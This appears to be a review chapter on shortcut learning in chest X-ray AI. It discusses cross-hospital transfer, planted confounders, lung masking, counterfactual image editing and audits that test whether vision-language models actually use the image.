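In networks built like DenseNet-121, the values in the unclipped heatmap add up to the score, apart from constants. The heatmap therefore shows which parts of the image contributed to the score, but it can't be used to check whether the network interpreted them correctly. If the network is wrong about a patch of lung, the heatmap will highlight that patch anyway.

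The enrichment measure counts heat anywhere in the chest as good, so a network that detected a pneumothorax from a chest drain could score as well as one that detected the air. No doctors looked at the heatmaps in the study, and a radiologist might notice the drain. The results are still a reason not to trust a prediction just because its heatmap looks sensible. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps more cautiously, to find possible shortcuts that they could then test by editing images.

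### Transfer between public collections

Rafferty and colleagues report the worst external results for MIMIC-CXR. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four public collections and tested them on all four. They used only standard views taken from behind the patient, so that differences between bedside and standing films wouldn't affect the results. The table gives the range of AUROCs, each averaged over six labels, including "No Finding".

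| Training data | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.76–0.89 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| CheXpert | 0.56–0.70 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.72–0.90 |
| PadChest | 0.48–0.68 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.92–0.94 |

A separate network almost perfectly identified which dataset an X-ray came from, with a sensitivity of 1.000 for MIMIC-CXR. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that differences between datasets, more than network design, cause the poor transfer.

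Some of these scores are too low to be a believable measure of what networks learn from MIMIC-CXR. An average of about 0.50 at Stanford would mean that the networks were guessing, even though one of the findings was pleural effusion, which is easy to see and which the same software labelled in both collections. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained a DenseNet on MIMIC-CXR that averaged 0.73 on CheXpert over five findings. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, also found large falls between collections, but reported that networks trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR transferred better than others. Chapagai and colleagues trained networks on ChestX-ray14 that scored above 0.80 at Stanford, where Rafferty's scored about 0.5, though the two studies used different labels and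 findings.

The results also vary oddly between similar networks. Trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, ResNet101 scored 0.860 and ResNeXt101 scored 0.485. At a fixed threshold, ResNet50 had an average sensitivity of 0.914 and specificity of 0.335 on CheXpert. With ROC curves of the usual shape, that would require an average AUROC of at least 0.62, but the paper lists 0.516. A technical mismatch, such as in how the software scaled each collection's brightness, could produce such erratic scores. Until someone reproduces them, 0.73 is a more credible estimate of how a network trained on MIMIC-CXR performs at Stanford.

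### Estimating external performance without external data

Many developers have no second hospital's data. Ong Ly and colleagues proposed estimating the fall from the training hospital alone. They shuffle the pixels of every X-ray at random, which destroys all the anatomy but keeps the overall proportions of dark and bright pixels. Then they train a second network on the shuffled images. If it does better than chance, something other than the shape of the chest predicts the labels. They subtract that advantage from the ordinary score:

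estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

For MIMIC-CXR, the internal AUROC was 0.85 and the shuffled one 0.63, which gives an estimate of about 0.73 after allowing for rounding.

| Training data | Test data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
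| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Public COVID-19 images | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The estimate was very close to the external score for MIMIC-CXR and close for COVID-19. For the networks trained on CheXpert, the uncorrected internal score was closer than the estimate. Across all the data tested, which included CT scans, ECGs and hospital notes, AUROC averaged 0.87 internally and 0.68 externally, and the estimate averaged 0.64.

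The shuffled networks were no better than chance on shuffled X-rays from another hospital, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.51 for the first four rows. This supports the idea that they had learned something specific to the training hospital, though it may not have been a shortcut. A large effusion makes the film whiter, and that real sign of disease could become unreliable when another hospital's software adjusts the brightness differently.

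The subtraction also assumes that the ordinary network relies on these cues as much as the shuffled network does, even though the ordinary network can also learn from the fluid and the shuffled network has only the cues. The good match for MIMIC-CXR may therefore come partly from errors that cancel out.

Training on images from more than one hospital didn't reliably help. A network trained on both MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 scored 0.85 internally but 0.69 at Stanford, slightly worse than the network trained on MIMIC-CXR alone. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that such a network may recognise the source of each image and apply that hospital's shortcuts, as Zech's networks did.

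Shuffling can't detect a shortcut that depends on shape and barely changes the balance of dark and bright pixels, such as a thin chest drain. Because a drain indicates much the same thing at most hospitals, the estimate and a real external test could agree closely and both overstate the classifier's performance on patients who haven't been treated yet.

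## Experiments that plant a confounder or alter the image

Testing a classifier at another hospital changes the patients, the machines and the labels all at once, so it is hard to say why its score falls. Experimenters instead change one thing and keep the rest the same. They can change the training data so that a confounder appears with the disease more or less often, or they can hide or redraw part of the X-ray in the test images.

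Erasing the pacemakers from the X-rays would distinguish the two hypothetical networks described earlier, because only the one that used pacemakers would then give lower scores. Comparing groups of patients could not distinguish them.

Researchers can test whether networks learn a confounder by training two of them in the same way, on data that differ only in how often the confounder occurs with the disease. Any consistent difference between the networks must then be due to the confounder. Zech's team did this by varying the pneumonia rates of two hospitals, and Brown's team by varying how age was associated with disease. These experiments show that networks learn a shortcut when the training data contain one, but they do not show that a network trained on ordinary data has learned it.

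### Effusion linked to the patient's sex

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared methods of preventing shortcuts. For one of their three tasks, they selected CheXpert training images so that 95% showed a man with a pleural effusion or a woman without one. The other 5% showed women with an effusion and men without. They then tested the networks on a set with no link between sex and effusion, and on one with the link reversed, where 95% of the images showed a woman with an effusion or a man without.

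An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.79 on the balanced set and 0.46 on the reversed one. It still recognised effusions, but it raised men's scores so much that a man without an effusion usually outranked a woman with one. About 90% of the positive–negative pairs in the reversed set consist of a woman with an effusion and a man without, while half of the pairs in the balanced set are of the same sex. If effusion is equally common in both sets, the two scores imply an AUROC of at least 0.87 among patients of the same sex.

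The simplest remedy is to rebalance the training set by repeating the rare images until all four combinations of sex and effusion are equally common. Here each rare image has to appear 19 times as often as a common one. This balances the training data in the same way that reweighting balances a test set.

Feature separation changes the network instead. The network condenses each image into four numbers, two for predicting effusion (*z*₁) and two for predicting sex (*z*₂), and training minimises

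classification error + λ × *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *D* measures how strongly the two sets of features depend on each other and λ sets the weight of that penalty. One choice for *D* is distance correlation, which checks whether images that are far apart in *z*₁ also tend to be far apart in *z*₂. Another is an estimate of mutual information called MINE, from a second network that learns to distinguish real combinations of *z*₁ and *z*₂ from shuffled ones. The benchmark also includes adversarial training, which keeps one set of features and adjusts it until a classifier can no longer predict sex from it.

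| Method | AUROC, no link | AUROC, link reversed | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 19 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52 |
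| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 5 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with feature separation works best. On this task, though, rebalancing alone did about as well, given that scores on the reversed set varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs. The combination had a clearer advantage on eye scans with a planted noise pattern, where it scored 0.98 against 0.90 for rebalancing alone. It also removed more information about sex from the effusion features. A simple classifier could predict sex from those features with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combination.

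Maximum mean discrepancy probably failed because of how the paper defines it. The formula compares the overall distribution of *z*₁ with that of *z*₂, and these would match if *z*₂ were a copy of *z*₁, so a low value is not evidence that the features are independent.

The ordinary network was also trained to predict sex, which may have made sex more prominent in its features than if it had been trained only on effusion. The fall to 0.46 may therefore overstate how much a standard classifier trained on the same images would drop.

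### Drains that predict pneumothorax perfectly

Rebalancing works by repeating the exceptions to a correlation, so the data must contain some. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a dataset with none. It selects 1,152 CheXpert patients, half with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain and half with neither. A network that detects only drains makes no errors on these data.

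They froze RAD-DINO, an image network already trained on X-rays, and trained only a last layer that computes a weighted sum of its features, *w* · *z*. They tested the model on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Compared with training on balanced data, training on data where pneumothorax and drains were perfectly linked lowered accuracy in the group where the model did worst from 56.0% to 33.3%.

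To remove the shortcut, the team added a penalty for relying on drains. They defined the drain direction, *v*, as the difference between the average features of X-rays with and without drains. For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights *w*, the simplest penalty is λ(*w* · *v*)². It keeps the score nearly constant when the features move along *v*, so the diagnosis should no longer depend on the drain even if the features still contain it. When drain labels were used to define *v*, the penalty closed most of the gap to balanced training.

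The team also tried to find the shortcut without drain labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that are each active in only a few places, and kept the 120 features that best separated training images with pneumothorax from those without. For each feature, an AI agent (Claude Opus 5.5) looked at five X-rays with the active regions highlighted and rated how likely the feature was to be a shortcut. One version of the agent was told that every pneumothorax patient had a drain. The second was told only to look for cues that are not evidence of pneumothorax, such as medical devices or lettering. The second version still found the drains, along with heart-monitor leads, image borders and printed text such as "portable". Penalties based on either version's choices performed as well as balanced training, and better in several cases.

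This is a promising way to find shortcuts that nobody thought to label, but the procedure still relied on drain labels. The team used 600 further X-rays to turn the agents' choices into directions, with 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, so they had to know which patients had a drain. They also tuned the method on a validation set with the same four groups. A hospital that didn't suspect drains wouldn't have either set.

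The test is also small. With 25 patients in a group, one patient changes the score by 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around 56% runs from about 37% to 73%. The experiment can't show that the agents' version was better than balanced training, and even balanced training did little better than chance in its worst group.

Freezing the image network also made the task easier. When the team trained the whole network on bird photographs, penalising one fixed direction caused the network to encode the unwanted information in another direction. Regularly updating the penalised direction largely solved this.

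### Contrast and sharpness

A shortcut can be a property of the image, such as contrast or sharpness, as well as an object in it. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied these two properties, which vary with the machine and its software. They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR into two halves, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Because all the images were normal and the split was random, the networks could succeed only by using the planted difference.

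The team first checked these detectors on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without the infection came from the same hospitals and months. The detectors should not have been able to separate the two groups, and their AUROCs were close to 0.5. After the team planted a difference in contrast or sharpness between the groups, the detectors separated them perfectly.

They then applied the detectors to COVIDx, a public collection assembled from several sources. The detectors had no information about COVID-19, but they separated positive from negative patients with an AUROC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test set and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three other collections. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford data scored 0.78 on its own test set and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same three collections.

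Like a probe, a detector can show that a shortcut is available but not that a classifier uses it. COVIDx may contain other differences between its sources, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole fall. The method is still useful for checking a dataset for shortcuts before training on it.

### Hiding the lungs

If a network can diagnose lung disease from an X-ray with the lungs blacked out, it must be using something other than the lungs' appearance. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mask of truth* with 93,203 X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on five versions of the images: complete, without the lungs, with only the lungs, and two more that used a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline.

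Networks trained and tested with a black rectangle over the lungs had AUROCs of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. Year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam together gave AUROCs of only 0.72 and 0.60, so the image outside the rectangle contained predictive information beyond those three facts. A radiology resident who looked at images without the lungs identified only 2 of the 35 findings present, one of them an enlarged heart that was still in view.

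The networks therefore used information that a doctor mostly couldn't, though some of it may still come from the disease. A mask that follows the lungs shows their shape, which an effusion changes, and even a rectangle shows their height and width. As with Ong Ly's shuffled pixels, an ordinary network may also rely less on such cues when the lungs are visible.

Sourget and colleagues took the network trained on complete images and tested it on masked ones. For all five findings, it did better on images with the lungs masked out than on images showing only the lungs. On the lung-only images, its AUROC for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis was near or below chance.

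The comparison is uneven because an image with everything except the lungs blacked out looks very unlike the training images. The similarity between the network's features for masked and complete images (1 means identical) averaged 0.76 when only the lungs were visible and 0.90 when only the lungs were hidden. A network can fail on a strange image even if it normally relies on the part that remains visible. An exact mask may also cut off the fluid of an effusion, which lies outside the lung. When the team widened the mask, the scores recovered to nearly those for complete images.

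*MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) also found that tight masks consistently lowered performance and looser ones did less harm, and it suggests that tight masks remove useful diagnostic context. Masking X-rays to prevent shortcuts may therefore remove real signs of disease, while differences in contrast and sharpness remain inside the mask.

### Adding a finding with an image generator

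Redrawing part of an X-ray disturbs the image less than blacking that part out. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) describes a tool that adds a finding to a real X-ray. The tool adds a moderate amount of random noise to the image, then removes the noise in steps, guided by a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass". The component that removes the noise comes from RoentGen, an image generator trained on MIMIC-CXR. As tested, the tool adds findings but doesn't remove them.

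A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited images, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays. They judged 93% of the images realistic. The requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of cases for six findings, but in 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the team dropped those two. When the readers saw edited images mixed with real ones, they judged 97% of the edited ones realistic.

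The team then gave four existing classifiers normal MIMIC-CXR images before and after an edit. In every classifier, adding one finding also changed the scores for others. ElixrB's scores changed the most: adding unrelated findings raised its scores for pneumonia and edema by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+'s scores changed the least, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use the presence of any disease as a shortcut for predicting the others.

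Some of the higher scores may have been correct. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to add edema, and in 35% to 50% of those edited to add one of the other findings, so a classifier that raised its cardiomegaly score for such an image was responding to something visible in it. The higher hernia scores after adding edema or a mass are better evidence of a shortcut, because the tool seldom added unrelated findings like a hernia. But percentiles exaggerate small changes, and a hernia score can rise above those of many other patients while staying far below any threshold for flagging a hernia.

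The team also trained a new classifier on ChestX-ray14 images and edited versions of them. The table compares the new classifier's AUROC with that of a public classifier trained only on the real images.

| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Edema | 0.77 to 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
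| Pleural effusion | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 | 0.66 to 0.68 |
| Hernia | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.66 to 0.88 | no label | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| Lung mass | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.62 to 0.61 | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.84 to 0.83 |

Most scores improved, including those at hospitals that supplied no images to either classifier or to the generator. But the improvement may not have come from removing a shortcut. RoentGen was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the edited images contained information from a second hospital about what each finding looks like. Different teams also trained the two classifiers, using different methods.

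When the team repeated the editing test, the new classifier reacted much less to unrelated findings. It had also learned a mild shortcut in the opposite direction. Because each edited image had exactly one finding added, the classifier lowered its score for one finding when it detected another, even though many hospital patients have several at once.

### Changing the direction of the X-ray

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) planted a confounder, whether the X-ray was taken from the front or from behind the patient, and edited the test images to see whether networks had learned it. They drew ten training sets from ChestX-ray14 with an increasingly strong link between view and effusion. In the most extreme set, 81% of the films taken from behind showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of those taken from the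 front.

The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on each set, then used their image generator, RadCF, to redraw every test image as if staff had taken it from the other side. This changed the network's answer on effusion in 11% of images when the link between view and effusion was weakest, and in 47% when it was strongest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so no one could have told from it that nearly half of the answers depended on the view when the link was strongest.

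They also tried adding redrawn images to the training data. With the strongest link, redrawing the test images then changed only 12% of answers, compared with 59% for an untreated network and 47% for one trained with rebalancing. The untreated network's figure was 47% in the first experiment, but it varied widely between runs. Rebalancing did worse here than in the benchmark on sex and effusion, perhaps because the most extreme training set had only 31 frontal films with an effusion to repeat.

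RadCF can also remove medical devices. A separate classifier labeled 73% of its device edits as successful on BRAX, a Brazilian dataset. If the edits were more reliable, researchers could use them to check the "wiring" shortcut that Janizek's team found in OpenFlamingo.

### Artefacts and unnaturally strong confounders

An image generator can leave traces that people don't notice but a classifier can detect. Zhang's contrast detector separated RoentGen's realistic-looking images from real MIMIC-CXR images with an AUROC equivalent to 0.95. RoentMod edits a real X-ray, which should preserve more of its contrast, and Cooke and colleagues found no major change in the distribution of pixel brightness. They acknowledge that invisible changes could still affect their results. They compared edited images with untouched originals, so a change in a classifier's output could be partly due to the editing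 itself.

The experiment on views deals with this objection better. Ordinary alterations, such as mirroring the image or changing its colours slightly, changed the networks' answers about equally often at every strength of the planted link, so the rise was not due to a general sensitivity to altered images. A fixed artefact of the generator can't easily explain the rise either, because the same generator edited the test images for all ten networks. Some of the 11% at the weakest link could be due to such an artefact, to the link itself, which was not quite zero in that training set, or to edits that accidentally altered the effusion.

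Retrained networks could learn to ignore one generator's edits while still relying on the view. Xing and colleagues therefore used different versions of RadCF to make the training images and to run the test. RoentMod's retraining experiment used the same tool for both, so its gains on real X-rays are stronger evidence than its success in the editing test.

Planted confounders are often much stronger than natural ones. Müller and Berens defend the 95% link they planted between sex and effusion by pointing to the COVID-19 data that DeGrave's team studied, but sex and effusion are never so closely linked in an ordinary hospital. Other experiments plant marks that no hospital produces, such as the squares and artificial noise added to CheXpert images in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025). Such extreme experiments show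 which remedies can work, but they provide little evidence of how much existing classifiers rely on shortcuts.

Varying the strength of the link makes the results easier to apply. On CheXpert, several remedies already helped when the link between sex and effusion was between 70% and 85%. In one intermediate training set for the view experiment, 77% of the films with an effusion and 17% of those without were taken from behind the patient. That link is close in strength to the natural one between drains and pneumothorax in the hand-labelled X-rays described earlier. At that strength, redrawing the view changed 25% of the network's answers, compared with 7% in the least biased set.

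## Whether models that also read text use the X-ray

A DenseNet-121 receives only pixels, so it can use a patient's history only if that history shows on the film. Newer vision-language models may also receive text, such as a question, the referring doctor's reason for the examination or an earlier report, and they can answer from that text. If the request includes "heart failure", for example, the model can use those words instead of inferring the condition from a pacemaker on the film.

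Even a bare question such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" can contain a clue to the answer, because people seldom ask about findings at random. Researchers measure how well the text alone predicts the answer by using a text-only control, a model that receives the question or the records but no image.

### Scores without an image

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on the X-rays in ReXGradient-160K. As a text-only control, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, fine-tuned a small language model on the public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, this model outscored all the leading commercial models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answer options.

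A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not evidence that a model can read X-rays. The comparison with radiologists is less meaningful because the control, unlike the radiologists, was trained on more than half a million of the benchmark's questions.

The team also tested four commercial models from 2025 on six medical and general benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. These percentages don't correct for guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% with images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. Guessing explains less on MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% on that benchmark with images and 43.9% without them.

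The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. When the team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. A control that uses this kind of prompt may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer with the image as without it. But the filter also discards questions that a model got right by luck, and the team warns against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

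Training that rewards only correct final answers may make models depend less on the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes tests of models on several kinds of medical image. One model, trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest accuracy (58.8%) and the lowest sensitivity to the image (39.8%).

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Removing the image is a crude test. In a 2026 audit of eight open-weight systems (which anyone can download and run), researchers replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three of the vision-language models then answered "no" to every question about a finding, so their accuracy equalled the share of questions whose correct answer was "no".

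The audit used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about frontal films from MIMIC-CXR:

- 452 ask about a finding that a radiologist had marked on the image, so the correct answer is always "yes".
- 1,400 rely on report-derived labels. For each of thirteen labels, the finding is present in 50 and absent in 50. Another 100 ask whether a normal X-ray shows any acute abnormality.
- 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the image accurately. Most of the sentences contain a planted error.

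Of the eight systems, five were vision-language models, two were text-only controls, and one was a vision-only classifier built on RAD-DINO, the image network that Fel's team used in their chest-drain experiment.

The main test keeps the question and changes the X-ray. Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a patient has a pneumothorax. The researchers repeat the question with an X-ray of another patient who has one, and the answer should stay the same. They then use an X-ray of a patient without one, and the answer should change to "no". They calculate a score from the answers that were correct on the original images:

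swap score = share that change with the opposite label − share that change with the same label

The table shows four invented models, each with 100 correct answers on the original X-rays.

| Model | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Reads the image, with errors | 20 | 55 | 0.35 |
| Reads the image perfectly | 0 | 100 | 1 |

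The subtraction is needed because the coin-tossing model often changes its answers, but not in response to the disease. The score also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays. The third model is right on 80 of the same-label replacements and 55 of the opposite-label ones, or 67.5% overall.

One of the real models, LLaVA-Med-7B, output "yes" for every image. Another, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed some answers when the image changed, but the changes didn't follow the label. The other three vision-language models and the vision-only classifier used the image, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when given an X-ray with the opposite label.

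The words may not have determined the other half, because the vision-only classifier, which never reads the question, also kept about 40% of its answers. It can still learn that a finding is common, because it has a separate output for each finding. A model that reads images poorly and tends to give one answer will keep many of its answers after a swap, with or without text.

The results also varied by finding. The four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation, but three of them changed less than 6% on atelectasis. A system that answers "yes" to almost every question about atelectasis would also rarely change its answers. MIMIC-CXR reports hardly ever rule atelectasis out, so a model trained on them would have few negative examples.

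Passing the swap test shows that a model uses the image, but not that it detects the disease. The researchers chose replacement X-rays only by their label for the finding being tested. If the patient with a pneumothorax has a chest drain and the patient without a pneumothorax has no drain, a model that detects only drains passes. Swapping X-rays only between patients with drains would remove that cue.

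### Why saying "yes" can score well

One of the text-only controls, a version of MedGemma-27B, scored 55.3% over all the questions, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral, which were given the X-rays.

The result is better evidence about those two models than about the control, because answering "no" to every question would have scored 52.0%. The control's 55.3% also excludes 251 sentence questions for which it output a request for the image instead of an answer. Counting those as wrong lowers its score to 49.8%.

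On the 452 questions where the finding is always present, the control scored 91.8%. It had no special knowledge of these patients, but it said "yes" to 92.6% of all the questions about findings, and always saying "yes" would have scored 100% on these 452.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this. A model that always answers "yes" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50% regardless of how many patients have the finding. On the 1,400 questions with report-derived labels, the control's balanced accuracy was 49.5%.

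The right answer is "no" for 576 of the 696 sentence questions. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, two of the models that used the image, were about 29 percentage points more accurate on these than the control, but almost all of that lead came from saying "no" more often. In balanced accuracy, which corrects for this, they led by less than one point, and the difference was not significant.

But a model can get a high balanced accuracy by answering according to how common each finding is. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about effusion, 80 of them with the answer "yes", and 100 about fracture, 20 of them with the answer "yes". A model that answers "yes" to every effusion question and "no" to every fracture question has a sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy of 80% without using the images. The audit prevented this by using equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each of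 its thirteen labels.

On the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the image, Gemma had the highest balanced accuracy of the vision-language models, at 63.4%, which was 10.4 points above the control. The vision-only classifier scored 66.0% on the questions it could answer, so being able to read text gave the larger models no visible advantage on this task.

### Covering the finding

For each of the 452 findings that radiologists had marked, the audit team covered the marked area with a black rectangle. They then covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed. The opposite-label column includes all the questions about findings.

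| System | Balanced accuracy | Opposite-label X-ray | Finding covered | Equal area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only classifier | 66.0% | 60% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63.4% | 54% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.0% | 48% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 57.4% | 53% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the finding changed more answers than covering an equal area elsewhere, so the first four systems depend at least partly on the part of the image that shows the finding. But covering it left most of their correct answers unchanged, and the most accurate system changed the fewest answers.

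A model that gives the same answer after the finding is covered isn't necessarily using a shortcut. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologist had marked the same finding in more than one place, and the other places stayed visible. The marks are also imprecise. When two radiologists checked 120 of them, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other only 47. Even radiologists kept most of their correct answers when the team covered the finding.

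The test also partly measures how close the model already was to giving a different answer. Qwen's average confidence was 82% for the correct answers that changed and 94% for those that didn't, so high confidence didn't indicate that the model had relied on the marked area.

Models that write whole reports are harder to test because a fluent report can look good without describing the patient. Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* that models can score well on word overlap with the radiologist's report by repeating safe, generic text and leaving out clinical terms.

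*SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) applied the covering test to eight report-writing models, using X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and the Spanish collection PadChest-GR, to look for two kinds of failure. In a "direct shortcut", the model still reports a finding after it is covered. In a "contextual shortcut", the model stops reporting a visible finding because a different one is covered.

How often this happened varied considerably between models and between the two collections. The models that scored best on the usual measures of report quality did not always depend most on the correct area of the X-ray, so a hospital can't use those measures to judge whether a model relies on the visible disease.

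A large effusion often compresses the lung next to it, so a radiologist who sees the effusion has good reason to suspect atelectasis. When a model shows a contextual failure by no longer reporting atelectasis once the effusion is hidden, hiding the effusion may have removed real evidence. Direct shortcuts are more worrying, although imprecise boxes can produce them too.

### When the accompanying text is wrong

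The text accompanying a hospital X-ray is usually informative but sometimes wrong. A benchmark published in August 2026 tests how models respond when it is wrong. A radiologist confirmed the main finding in 240 MIMIC-CXR cases and chose a plausible but wrong alternative for each. Ten vision-language models first chose one of twelve options using only the X-ray. The researchers then added either reliable context or context pointing to the wrong alternative, and counted how often a model changed a correct answer.

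| Added context | Switched, reliable context | Switched, misleading context | Misled switches that chose the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note on the X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The reliable context serves as a baseline, much as the same-label swap does. Models changed 46% of their correct answers when given a misleading reason for the examination and 31% when given a genuine one, so much of the switching is due to instability rather than to what the text suggested. For preliminary notes, the gap between misleading and reliable versions is 65 percentage points, and most of the new answers matched the note. Misleading images and arrows also changed many answers, but seldom to the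 finding they suggested.

The models were poor at the basic task, which weakens the results. Their accuracy from the image alone ranged from 8.3%, the rate expected from guessing among twelve options, to 35.8%. Some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which almost any change to the prompt could overturn.

Following a doctor's note is often sensible. Average accuracy rose from about 24% to 66% when the models were given a note based on the actual report, but fell to 9% when the note was misleading. The models mostly repeated the note's mistakes, which a second reader is supposed to catch. A test that supplies such notes therefore mainly measures whether the notes are right.

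Instructions can reduce the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image if the context disagreed with it, misleading notes changed 41% of its correct answers, down from 77%. Telling it only that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference. The main tests used short, direct answers with little or no reasoning, so they may not show what the same models can do with more time.

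### Adding the reason for the examination

In *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification*, Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2025) deliberately gave their classifier, CaMCheX, the patient's details. It takes up to four X-rays from one study, the reason for the examination, and the vital signs that emergency staff recorded, such as temperature and heart rate. Separate networks process the frontal views, the side views and the text, and a transformer combines the results. The table gives its scores on MIMIC-CXR, averaged over 26 labels. Mean average precision summarises the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct at different thresholds.

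| Input | AUROC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs only | 0.580 | 0.128 |
| Reason for examination only | 0.745 | 0.268 |
| One X-ray | 0.837 | 0.346 |
| All X-rays in the study | 0.859 | 0.392 |
| X-rays and reason | 0.903 | 0.551 |
| X-rays, reason and vital signs | 0.916 | 0.576 |

The score for the reason alone is almost the same as the 0.749 that Shahid and Iqbal found on another collection with five findings. Adding the reason to the X-rays improved the scores more than adding the extra views did.

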